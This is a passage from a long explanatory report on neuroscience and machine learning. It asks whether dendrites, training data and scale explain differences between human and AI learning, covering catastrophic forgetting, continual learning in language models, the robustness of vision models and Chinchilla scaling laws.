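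The protection also takes a lot of parameters. Each neuron had one segment per task, and each segment received a context of 784 values, as many as the image has pixels. If every segment connects to the whole context, two layers of 2,048 neurons learning 100 tasks need 2 × 2,048 × 100 × 784, or about 321 million, segment weights. The rest of the network has fewer than 6 million weights. On ten tasks, the dendritic network beat deeper ordinary networks with roughly as many parameters, so the extra weights alone don't explain its success. But a person learns thousands of skills, and a real neuron has perhaps a few dozen branches that can spike independently, so each branch would have to serve many skills.

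### Where the context comes from

Identifying the current task is part of the problem. The robot received a label identifying the task. For the digits, Iyer and colleagues averaged each task's training images and stored the result as that task's context. When a new image arrived, the network picked the stored average closest to it. This works well for shuffled pixels because each shuffle produces a very different average image.

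Sarfraz and colleagues tried the same dendrites on two tests where the context is harder to recognise. One used the rotated digits, and in the other the network learned the ten digits two at a time and then had to tell all ten apart. The table gives accuracy in per cent after the last task. In the rows that combine dendrites with something else, the network's neurons are also divided into excitatory and inhibitory groups, which made little difference by itself.

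| Method | Shuffled pixels, 20 tasks | Rotated digits, 20 tasks | Two new digits at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.2 | 51.9 | 19.8 |
| Dendrites | 91.7 | 48.2 | 20.0 |
| Dendrites and weight protection | 95.4 | 65.0 | 27.3 |
| Dendrites and replay | 94.3 | 83.5 | 86.9 |
| All mechanisms together | 96.5 | 91.3 | 89.9 |
| All tasks trained at once | 97.6 | 98.2 | 94.5 |

Dendrites made a large difference only on the shuffled pixels. On the rotated digits they did slightly worse than ordinary training, probably because the average image hardly changes when the digits turn by 8 degrees, so the gate can't separate neighbouring tasks. On the last test, a network that remembered only the final two digits would score 20%. Replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training, greatly improved scores on both the rotated digits and the last test.

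These results matter because tasks in real life usually have more in common than the shuffled-digit tasks do. A nurse who moves to a new ward works with mostly similar equipment, patients and forms, and needs to reuse most of what they learned on the old one. Gates that separate tasks too completely would prevent that reuse.

### Gating without dendrites

An earlier method, context-dependent gating, also gives each task its own set of neurons, but it uses point neurons and switches off a fixed selection of them for each task. Iyer and colleagues report that their network did significantly better than this method after many tasks. When both were combined with synaptic intelligence, context-dependent gating did slightly better.

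The older method has one advantage in this comparison, because it must be told the task during testing and the dendritic network isn't. But the dendritic network gets that information from the stored averages, which are separate software and not part of any dendrite. A programmer could use the same averages to choose which point neurons to switch off. The segments compute weighted sums, as point neurons do, and artificial networks routinely multiply one signal by another. The gain therefore seems to come from gating and sparse activity. Something similar may explain why Chavlis and Poirazi's sparsely connected networks did better when classes arrived one at a time.

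The brain may still use dendrites for gating. In the rule-switching experiment on mice described earlier, *Dendritic computation for rule-based flexible categorization*, the upper dendrites carried a rule that the animals had inferred. Those dendrites therefore had the kind of context signal that Iyer and colleagues' network needs, without anyone supplying a label. Baronig and Legenstein (2024), in *Context association in pyramidal neurons through local synaptic plasticity in apical dendrites*, derived a learning rule that could let upper dendrites link such signals with sensory features. Neither result explains how the brain works out which context it is in. An artificial system would also have to do this to get the same protection against forgetting, whatever kind of units it used.

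### Letting one branch learn at a time

Another way to prevent forgetting is to control which synapses can change, rather than which neurons are active. Sebastian Onasch, Christoph Miehl and colleagues published a model of this kind in 2026, and SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026) summarises it. Each neuron in the model communicates in spikes and has several nonlinear dendritic branches. Inhibitory signals that depend on the context allow learning in some branches and block it in the others.

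The aim is to let one neuron belong to several assemblies, which are groups of strongly connected neurons that fire together and may represent a particular thing. Suppose a neuron joins an assembly for a barking dog through synapses on one dendritic branch. If inhibition keeps those synapses from changing while the network learns about a doorbell, the neuron can join an assembly for the doorbell through another branch. An early version of the study, *Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity*, therefore treats dendritic compartments, rather than whole neurons, as the places where learning happens.

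The assemblies overlapped without erasing one another, and part of the original input was enough to reactivate each one. They could also form links across several simulated brain areas. In one task, the network used sounds to separate images that were impossible to tell apart by sight. Sharing neurons in this way is an advantage because a network that gives every task its own neurons runs out of them.

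Dendrites may also help keep a network's activity stable as it learns. When active synapses strengthen, the neurons fire more, which strengthens the synapses further, and the activity can run out of control. An earlier modeling study, *Dendrites help mitigate the plasticity-stability dilemma* (Wilmes and Clopath, 2023), proposed that controlling learning separately in each compartment allows large changes in synapses without this instability.

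Both models show that dendrites could let the brain keep learning without forgetting. But as with the gates, an artificial network can get a similar effect by freezing some of its weights during each task. And the inhibition can protect earlier learning only if it differs between contexts.

### Do memories use separate branches?

The most direct evidence comes from *Branch-specific dendritic Ca(2+) spikes cause persistent synaptic plasticity* (Cichon and Gan, 2015), a study of the upper dendrites of layer 5 neurons in the motor cortex of mice learning movement tasks. Different tasks, such as running forwards and running backwards, set off calcium spikes on different branches of the same neuron. The spikes caused lasting strengthening of spines that were active at the time (spines are the small bumps on a dendrite that carry most of its excitatory synapses).

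Cichon and Gan then switched off a class of inhibitory cells. With these cells off, the two tasks often triggered spikes on the same branches, and spines that had strengthened during one task weakened during the other. Learning the second task also reduced the mice's improvement on the first. This is close to the experiment needed to test the models, because it removed the separation between the tasks and the forgetting returned. However, switching off inhibitory cells has other effects on the cortex, so the shared branches may not have been the only cause.

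#### How independent the branches are

Other recordings make it less clear that branches often act separately. Kerlin, Mohar and colleagues (2019), in *Functional clustering of dendritic activity during decision-making*, imaged long stretches of dendrite in mice as they felt for a pole with their whiskers and then licked left or right. Most calcium signals appeared throughout the cell at once. After allowing for false alarms, only about 4% of the dendritic activity in upper-layer neurons occurred without activity in the cell body. In the upper dendrites of layer 5 neurons, about 15% occurred without activity in the trunk that connects them to the cell body. *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons* reports that, in the visual cortex, signals in different upper branches of the same neuron had a correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect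 step).

These findings don't flatly contradict Cichon and Gan. The mice in Kerlin and colleagues' study did only one task, so the experiment couldn't test whether a second task would use other branches. Spines within about 10 micrometres of each other also tended to respond to the same part of the task. But if nearly all large signals reach the whole cell, a model in which each branch handles its own task needs another way to keep learning local. Kastellakis, Tasciotti and colleagues (2023) argue for the branch as a unit of memory in their review *The dendritic engram*, but they acknowledge that most calcium studies find closely correlated activity in the dendrites and cell body.

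#### Memories that share a branch

Sharing a branch can also be useful. In *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories* (Sehgal, Almeida Filho et al., 2025), mice explored unfamiliar surroundings either five hours or seven days apart. The two visits tended to activate the same dendritic segments when they were five hours apart, but not when they were seven days apart. With the five-hour gap, 43% of the new spines that grew after the second visit were within 5 micrometres of spines added after the first, compared with 20% with the seven-day gap. In mice that stayed in their cages, the figure was 32% for both intervals.

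Mice link memories that form close together in time. If they visit one place soon after another and receive a shock in the second, they also freeze in the first. Memories of places visited two days apart don't normally become linked, but Sehgal and colleagues linked them by using light on the intervening day to reactivate dendrites that had been active during the first visit. The light hardly affected the cell bodies, so this is good evidence that dendrites help determine which memories become linked.

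This finding also complicates the idea that branches exist to keep memories apart. If timing decides which branch a memory uses, two unrelated skills learned on the same afternoon would tend to share branches and could interfere with each other. Cichon and Gan's results suggest that inhibition may separate them, but they studied movement, while Sehgal and colleagues studied places, in a different part of the cortex.

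#### Going back to an old rule

A good memory should also make it easy to return to an old skill. *Mechanism for flexible thinking and learning identified in the brain* describes an experiment at Humboldt University in Berlin in which mice took up to two weeks to learn to lick on the side where they had felt a puff of air. They then switched to a simpler rule, always licking left, and later went back to the first rule. An early version of the study, *Tuft dendrites in frontal motor cortex enable flexible learning* (Maristany de las Casas, Killmann and colleagues, 2025), reports that the mice normally recovered the harder rule within one session, so they had kept a good deal of it.

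The researchers drastically slowed this recovery by activating cells that inhibit the upper dendrites while the mice found out whether they had earned a reward. The same inhibition did not affect the switch to the simpler rule, and inhibiting the dendrites while the mice made their choice did not impair their use of a rule they already knew. The dendrites therefore seem to matter more for relearning a skill than for retaining it. When the mice went back to the harder rule, their dendrites did not return to their original pattern of activity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a rule stays stored unchanged on its own branches until the animal needs it again.

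The hippocampus recordings described earlier fit the protective account better. Mesa reports that when the researchers moved a reward, the outer dendrites kept information about its old location longer than dendrites near the cell body did. Poirazi, who was not involved in the study, thinks this may let a cell adapt quickly without losing what it had already learned.

### Remembering by replay

The main rival explanation is that a division of labour between brain regions protects against forgetting. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain has two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores new events quickly, while the cortex learns slowly. The hippocampus keeps reactivating stored events so that new experience reaches the cortex mixed with old. In the toy example, alternating between tasks A and B would lead the network to w = 1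 and v = −2, because a correction from A would soon follow every step towards B.

Evidence from people with damage to the hippocampus strongly supports this idea. After surgeons removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus in 1953, he could form almost no new memories of events, but he still remembered much of his childhood. Researchers have also recorded replay in animals. Neuroscience News describes a recent study by NYU Langone researchers in which cells in the hippocampus repeated their waking patterns during sleep, apparently strengthening the memories. It also suggests that replay could be a template for curing catastrophic forgetting in AI, although AI researchers have used replay for decades.

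Replay works without dendrites, and in the tests by Sarfraz and colleagues it was the most effective single addition on two of the three problems. But it requires storing old examples and taking time to go through them. A brain can't replay a whole life every night, so it must either choose what to replay or protect some memories in another way. Dendrites may also be involved in replay. Mesa reports that dendrites that were active together while a mouse explored stayed coordinated during the bursts of activity in which replay occurs.

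### Protecting important weights

Another family of methods leaves the neurons alone and makes some weights harder to change. Aryal (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?*, gives the form that they share. While a network learns a new task, training adds a penalty to the usual error:

penalty = λ × Σ Ωᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after the earlier tasks, Ωᵢ is an estimate of how much those tasks depend on it, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. In the toy example, task A depends on w but not on v, whose input was 0, so Ω is positive for w and 0 for v. The network can then learn task B without any penalty by leaving w at 1 and moving v to −2, which solves both tasks.

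The methods differ in how they estimate importance. Elastic weight consolidation measures how sensitive the network's predicted probabilities are to each weight. Synaptic intelligence adds up how much each weight's changes reduced the error during training. All of them work less well when an old task and a new one depend on the same weight, and a network that protects its weights too much can learn little more. In the table above, adding weight protection to dendrites raised accuracy by about 17 points on the rotated digits but only about 7 when new digits arrived in pairs.

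Neuroscientists had found thin tubes that connect the dendrites of neighbouring neurons. Inspired by this, Aryal added temporary links through which artificial neurons could share their importance values. Links between neurons that were active together gave no significant benefit, but random links raised accuracy on 20 shuffled-digit tasks by between 1.5 and 2.6 points. Random sharing helped because it pulls each noisy estimate towards the average, and doing the same averaging directly, without any links, reproduced the gain. When Aryal applied the averaging to elastic weight consolidation, it added nearly 20 points if the importance estimates came from only 10 examples, and nothing if they came from 1,000. This is a useful warning for research on dendrites, because a design borrowed from biology can work for a much simpler reason.

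Synapses may also protect memories by changing at several speeds. In some models, each synapse has a fast value, which sets its present strength, and slower hidden values, which follow the fast one and pull it back. Suppose a synapse has one slow value, and long practice has brought both values to 1. A short spell on another task might push the fast value to −1 but move the slow one only to 0.9, so the old strength gradually returns once the other task stops. Such a synapse is more complicated than a single weight, but the mechanism doesn't involve dendrites, and an artificial network can imitate it by storing one or two extra numbers per weight.

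### How language models learn after release

Companies that train language models can avoid much catastrophic forgetting because they keep their old training data and can mix it with new data. Forgetting is harder to avoid when a model is meant to learn on the job, from one user or one workplace, between training runs.

The simplest approach is a long context, which keeps everything relevant in the model's input. Some models accept about a million tokens. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person hears or reads about 39,000 tokens in a 15-hour day, so a million tokens is less than a month of language. The model keeps its earlier skills, but it loses what it learned from the input once that input is removed.

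Stored notes last longer, because a model can write down what it has learned and read it in a later session. Patel argued in a 2025 essay that this is a poor substitute for practice, and compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. Patel also complained that a coding assistant would undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary of their session had left out the reason for it.

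thezvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, suggests putting such reasons in comments in the code, where the model will see them again. Mowshowitz also points out that a model can read far more notes than a student can, build tools for itself and retry from the same starting point as often as necessary. Both have a point. Notes are good for facts, preferences and procedures that someone can put into words. They work less well for a skill that depends on many small adjustments, unless the model can turn the skill into a program.

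The third approach is to update the parameters during use, which brings back catastrophic forgetting. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a language model new facts and then tested it on general-knowledge questions it could previously answer. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training on the new facts, and by 71% when they trained only a small set of added weights. They then tried a model that has a large table of memory slots and uses only a few at a time. They changed only the slots that the model used unusually heavily for the new facts. It learned the facts just as well, and its score fell by 11%. Sparse, selective updating therefore greatly reduces forgetting in a language model built from simple units, much as it does in Iyer and colleagues' network.

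In work published in January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues instead used a model to teach a copy of itself. The teacher has demonstrations of a skill in its input, while the copy has none and trains on its own attempts. One model could learn several skills in sequence this way with little loss of the earlier ones. The method turns what a model picks up from its input into a lasting change in its parameters, although someone still has to provide the demonstrations.

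Forgetting may not be the main obstacle. In a response that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and then changing a lot. Greenblatt thought AI systems were worse at judging their own results reliably and at learning much from each one, but he saw these as differences of degree that were already shrinking. If he is right, a model with perfect protection against forgetting would still have trouble learning from a single correction. For example, an employee who hears once that a client wants unrounded figures has to work out whether this applies to one table, to every report for that client or to everyone's reports, and protection against forgetting wouldn't help a model do that.

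## Are people still more robust than AI, and are dendrites the reason?

The best models now recognise objects in distorted photographs as well as people do, or better. People seem to be much harder to fool with images built to deceive, and in July 2026 they were far ahead of frontier models on unfamiliar visual puzzles. All of these abilities count as robustness, but a system can be good at one and bad at another. There is little evidence that dendrites explain the remaining differences. Tests of dendritic networks have been small, and changing a network's training data has made more difference.

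### Distorted photographs

In 2018 people were clearly more robust than AI. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three well-known networks on photographs altered in twelve ways, including blur, noise, low contrast and rotation. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain, and then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or car. Most of the twelve experiments had five or six participants, and there were 82,880 trials in all. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better on everything else, by a wide margin for noise, blur and rotation.

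Training on distorted pictures helped networks only with the kind of distortion they were trained on. A network trained on one kind of noise beat people on that kind. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than guessing on uniform noise.

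Three years later the gap had mostly closed. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, with 85,120 human trials. On 12 of the sets, the best models were more accurate than people. People still did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images, and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The largest improvement came from training on more images (14 million to 940 million instead of about one million), even for networks of a standard design. According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), none of these networks came close to people on blurred images.

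The internet is full of blurry and noisy photographs, so models trained on it may have learned those distortions. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that hardly ever occur online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with small stickers cut from other photographs. They tested 58 vision models, two general-purpose chatbots and 19 students. Each student judged 600 images and had 2.5 seconds to look at each, rather than the brief glimpse allowed in the earlier studies. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five strengths of distortion.

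| Distortion | Average person | Best person | GPT-4o | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 42.8 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 45.4 | 58.2 |
| Glitches | 71.0 | 78.7 | 65.1 | 78.2 |
| Light and dark squares | 53.1 | 63.4 | 80.1 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes on top | 34.3 | 40.4 | 54.2 | 81.0 |
| Stickers on top | 29.1 | 35.7 | 36.5 | 53.4 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 67.5 |

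The best model beat the average person on every distortion, and the best person beat it only on mosaics and glitches. Some of the models' lead may come from clues that people ignore. The stickers hid between 66% and 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models used small bits of background. Most of the models had also trained on ImageNet, the standard collection that supplied the photographs. Li and colleagues used photographs that developers keep out of training, so the models had not seen them or the distortions before, but most had trained on similar ones.

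Models still make different mistakes from people. In the LAION-C tests, agreement between people's and models' errors never rose much above 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same images. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, argue that such differences begin early in vision, before memory and deliberation have much influence.

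Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, found a similar result with photographs of household objects in odd positions and places. They showed 25 people 600 pictures, with ten possible answers. People got 92% right after seeing a picture for 200 milliseconds and 86% after 50. CoCa, a model trained on images and text together, matched people's accuracy at 200 milliseconds and may have done slightly better than they did at 50. When asked to name the objects without a list of choices, people did about as well as before, but models did worse unless they had extra training for the task.

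Models that answer questions about images can also be fragile in ways that are hard to predict. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested four families of open models under 133 combinations of distortion and strength. A mild frosted-glass blur lowered scores on one test by about 8 points on average, while enlarging or warping an image lowered scores by as much as 34 points. Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to help. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), reasoning models handled corrupted images about as well as the models they were built from. Neither result includes a human score, so we can't use them to judge how far the models are behind people.

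### How many pictures do children need?

Even where models match people, they may have needed more experience to do so. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) tested this with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Some saw pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, and others saw pictures with smeared and scrambled outlines.

The youngest children, aged four to six, knew fewer of the objects than adults did. They recognised 36% of the undistorted clocks, for instance, compared with 97% for adults. But distortion reduced the children's and adults' scores by nearly the same proportion. The children also did better on distorted images than networks trained on 1.3 million photographs.

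Huber and colleagues then estimated how many pictures a child has seen. Eyes settle on a new point roughly three times a second, so counting each pause as a picture gives 779 million by the age of 13 to 15. Training SWAG, a model about as robust as children of that age, took two passes through 3.6 billion photographs, or about nine times as many pictures. Most glances around a room show much the same thing, so this probably overcounts the child's pictures. If the child saw one new picture a second, SWAG's total would be 24 to 32 times the child's.

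One model, BiT-M, came closer. It learned from 14 million different photographs and was about as robust as a child of six or seven. A child that age has been awake for about 100 million seconds and would have seen about 13 million pictures, counting one new picture every eight seconds. But BiT-M went through its photographs many times, so counting repeats, it too needed more pictures than a child.

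*Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* reports that children as young as three could identify objects from sparse images shown for a tenth of a second. According to Temple University (2025), the only models that did better had more visual experience than a person could ever have.

These comparisons suggest that human vision is more data-efficient than AI, though by much less than the factor of at least 50,000 for words. They can't show why, because a four-year-old has also spent four years moving around objects and handling them, and has whatever visual abilities people are born with.

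### Training in the order infants see

What a child sees changes with age. A newborn's world is blurred, faint and almost colourless, whereas networks usually train on sharp colour photographs from the start. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, collected measurements of human sight from birth to 25 and used them to alter a network's training images. For each simulated age, they did three things:

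1. They blurred the image to match how sharply people see at that age.
2. They separated it into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, and deleted those too weak to see at that age.
3. They mixed the colour image with a grey copy, using the formula (1 − S) × grey + S × colour, where S rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult.

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard network built from point neurons, on 1.5 million photographs and compared it with an identical network trained only on the sharp versions. In the main version of the training, each pass through the photographs represented two months of life, so 25 years took 150 passes.

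The ordinary network relied heavily on texture. Shown an aeroplane shape covered in elephant skin, it tended to answer "elephant". When its answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape only 34% of the time, compared with about 96% for adults. The network trained on infant-like images matched the shape 83% of the time, but it was 4.3 points less accurate on normal photographs. Another version matched the shape 70% of the time and was 2 points more accurate than the ordinary network.

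Robustness improved too. On blurred objects and faces, the main version's scores roughly tracked those of 20 people. Earlier networks had lagged on blurred images. With strong noise, blur or bad weather, the main version was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network, and with poor image quality it was three to four times as accurate. A version trained on ImageNet also found 36% of the abstract shapes hidden in scenes, compared with 15% for GPT-4o and 21% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are both far larger.

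When Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, the network relied less on shape than when it saw the images in age order. Contrast mattered most. The network chose by shape 73% of the time when only contrast changed with age, and 41% when only blur did. Since the reported benefit of the right order concerns shape, some of the robustness to distortion may come simply from training on degraded pictures.

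The neurons and the number of photographs stayed the same in this experiment, so the kind of experience can account for a good deal of robustness by itself. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues note that children born with cataracts can have lasting trouble recognising how parts fit together, even after surgery to remove the cataracts. Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* reports that training machines on video from infants' head cameras, in its natural order, improved later recognition.

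### Inputs built to deceive

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image that are meant to cause a mistake. A simple version, the fast gradient sign method, calculates whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the network's error. It then moves every pixel a little in the harmful direction:

new pixel = old pixel + ε × (1 or −1)

Here ε is the size of the change to each input. Suppose a point neuron has 784 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and ε is 0.01. If every change pushes the total the same way, the total moves by 784 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.78. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.03. A network can therefore tolerate plenty of random noise but still be easily led into mistakes by equally small changes chosen to add up.

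People are much harder to fool with such images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), a small group of people correctly labelled about 90% of the attacked CIFAR-10 photographs. The attacks had changed most of the other 10% so much that the original label no longer fitted. The study estimated that a network would need about 10³⁰ FLOP to match people, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. It extrapolated from the training methods of 2024, so a better method could make that figure irrelevant.

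The comparison also favours people because the attacker uses the network's own weights to design the changes to the image, and nobody can yet do the same with a human brain. People might do considerably worse if someone could.

Making a network more resistant to attacks can make it less robust in other ways. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that the more strongly a network had been trained on deceptive images, the worse it coped with ordinary distortions. Rotating the picture by 90 degrees caused a 50% drop in accuracy. By contrast, the infant-like training raised accuracy under one common attack from 11% to 39% and also helped with noise and blur.

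### Unfamiliar situations

Recognising a distorted dog is very different from working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) comes closer to testing the second ability. It used 17 visual tasks, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions, with five questions each. Three people averaged 96.1%. At their highest effort settings, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 9 of the 85 questions correctly (10.6%) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 3 (3.5%). GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the tasks.

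People did far better than these models on this test. But counting tangled loops mostly requires following lines and looking again at the right places, so the models may have failed because of how they take in an image rather than because the task was new. A model that can't count loops might still handle an unfamiliar problem in text or code well. The results date from July 2026, and newer models may do better. The results also don't show whether neurons explain the gap, since people differ from these models in many other ways, including how they move their eyes.

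### Do dendrites make networks more robust?

Dendrites could plausibly help protect against adversarial attacks. A small change in input doesn't alter whether a branch spikes if the branch is far above or below its threshold, so thousands of tiny changes might have little effect on the cell. Aran Nayebi and Surya Ganguli used this idea in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017). They trained networks without dendrites to keep their ordinary units at the extremes of their range, and the networks appeared to resist attacks very well.

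The protection was probably an illusion. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained a small network in the same way. It got 96.6% right under a standard attack, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary network. But its units were so far into their flat range that the computer calculated a harmful direction of exactly zero for more than 98% of pixels, so the attack left most images unchanged. After a simple correction to the calculation, accuracy under attack fell to 1.7%. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they couldn't be certain that the original networks would fail in the same way.

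The broadest direct test of dendrites used networks whose neurons communicate in spikes. In *Flexible and Scalable Deep Dendritic Spiking Neural Networks with Multiple Nonlinear Branching*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2024) gave each neuron several nonlinear branches and compared these networks with similar ones built from spiking point neurons. After training on clean pictures of clothing, the dendritic networks did better on noisy ones at every noise level, and they also did better on small photographs with 20 kinds of corruption.

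A harder test set used 15 kinds of image corruption. These raised the error rate less in a network with four dendritic branches per neuron than in the point-neuron network, but the dendritic network still made slightly more errors on the corrupted images because it was less accurate on clean images to begin with.

Under the simple attack described above, 10 of 12 dendritic designs lost less accuracy than the point-neuron network. The best of them had only one branch per neuron, so separate branches can't explain its advantage. Huang and colleagues left tests on ImageNet to future work.

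Other evidence is just as limited in scale. Chavlis and Poirazi's noise test used small images of clothing and scores that combined accuracy with network size. In *Impact of dendritic non-linearities on the computational capabilities of neurons* (2024), nonlinear dendrites helped a single model neuron tolerate random changes in its synapses. This tolerance could be useful in a brain, where synapses are unreliable, but an artificial network's weights stay fixed after training unless someone changes them.

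More data and larger models have had much clearer effects. On the LAION-C distortions, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 19.9%, while the best model, a far larger network trained on many more images, scored 67.5%. Infant-like training more than tripled accuracy under one attack without changing the neurons. These tests differ too much from those of Huang and colleagues to compare the results exactly, but no dendritic network has shown a gain that large on a similarly difficult test.

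Dendrites are also only one of the biological features that might help. A neuron in the cortex responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) imitated this by adding noise to the activity inside artificial networks. The networks became more robust when the noise was patterned on the changes in activity that altered images cause. For natural changes to an image, however, noise tailored to one kind of change gave little protection against others. Training on one distortion had similarly failed to help with another in the 2018 work.

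## Could the brain's size account for the gap?

The brain's size probably accounts for only a small part of the gap, which is a factor of at least 50,000 by word count. Larger networks need less data, and the brain has perhaps 10 to 30 times as many synapses as a frontier model has parameters. But according to the best-known formula, even an infinitely large network would need only about seven to nine times less data than a model with a good balance of size and data. Experiments on small amounts of text have mostly cut the data needed by a factor of 2 to 13, and much of that reduction came from better training methods.

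### Synapses and parameters

The simplest way to compare the brain's size with a model's is to count each synapse as one parameter. The adult brain has an estimated 100 trillion to 150 trillion synapses, and infants probably have more. The leading AI companies don't publish parameter counts, but Patel estimates that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion, and some outside estimates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos are nearer 10 trillion.

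The comparison is very rough because nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth. If dendrites do a lot of useful computation, counting synapses underestimates the brain's effective size. But many synapses serve balance, movement and other functions that a language model doesn't need.

Still, it makes sense that the brain has far more adjustable connections than a language model and learns from far less data. An animal can't get more experience than fits into its life, but it can grow more synapses. A company can collect more text, while a larger model costs more to run every time someone uses it.

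### How much data a larger network saves

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. The best-known one comes from a 2022 study in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models. It takes its name from Chinchilla, the model they built with its help:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss measures the model's error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from having too little data.

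Suppose the size term is k times the data term. An infinitely large network has no size term, so it can reach the same loss with a data term 1 + k times as large. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^β, the infinitely large network needs (1 + k)^(1/β) times less data.

The value of k depends on how the developer balanced size against data. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. A compute-optimal model has the lowest loss for a fixed number of operations, which occurs when α times the size term equals β times the data term, so k = β/α. Hoffmann and colleagues published α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give k = 0.82 and a saving of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5 times.

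Those constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected values, 0.348 and 0.366, reduce the saving to a factor of about 7. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original advice on balancing model size and data.

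Other estimates of the constants give similar results. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the same formula to a different set of models and got 0.283 for α and 0.435 for β, which again give a saving of about 8.5 times. The ends of the paper's confidence intervals give savings of about 6 to 13 times. Whatever the value of β, the saving for a compute-optimal model can't exceed e^(1/α), which is about 19 when α is 0.34. A saving of 50,000 times would require an α below about 0.09.

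The table applies the corrected formula to a model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens. This is a very long extrapolation, because the largest models in the original study had about 16 billion parameters.

| Parameters | Tokens needed for the same loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 100 trillion | none |
| 100 trillion (one per synapse) | 21 trillion | 4.7 times |
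| 100,000 trillion (a thousand per synapse) | 13 trillion | 7.9 times |
| Infinitely many | 12 trillion | 8.3 times |

Even the infinitely large network would need 60,000 times a person's 200 million tokens.

### What complex neurons would have to change

The table shows that, under this formula, complex neurons can't explain the gap if they simply make the brain a bigger network than its synapse count suggests. Counting each synapse as a thousand parameters raises the saving only from 4.7 to 7.9 times, because the size term is already small and the shortage of data causes nearly all the remaining loss.

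Neuron complexity would instead have to change how much a network learns from each token, by changing the constants or exponents. If B stayed the same, β would have to rise from 0.37 to about 0.58 for an infinitely large network to reach the same loss with 200 million tokens. No experiment has shown that dendrites raise β, though the BabyLM test proposed earlier could measure whether they do.

### Small models trained on a lot of data

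Size matters more when a model is small relative to the amount of data it trains on. Developers often build such models because they are cheaper to run. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, but Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that developers now use as many as 2,000.

That is about 100 times the compute-optimal amount of data. With the original constants, the size term is about three times the data term, so an infinitely large network would need about 140 times less data (4^(1/0.28)). The corrected constants give about 180. Much of this saving comes from reversing a deliberate choice to use more data and fewer parameters. Even so, the saving is far below a factor of 50,000, which would require a size term about 20 times the data term.

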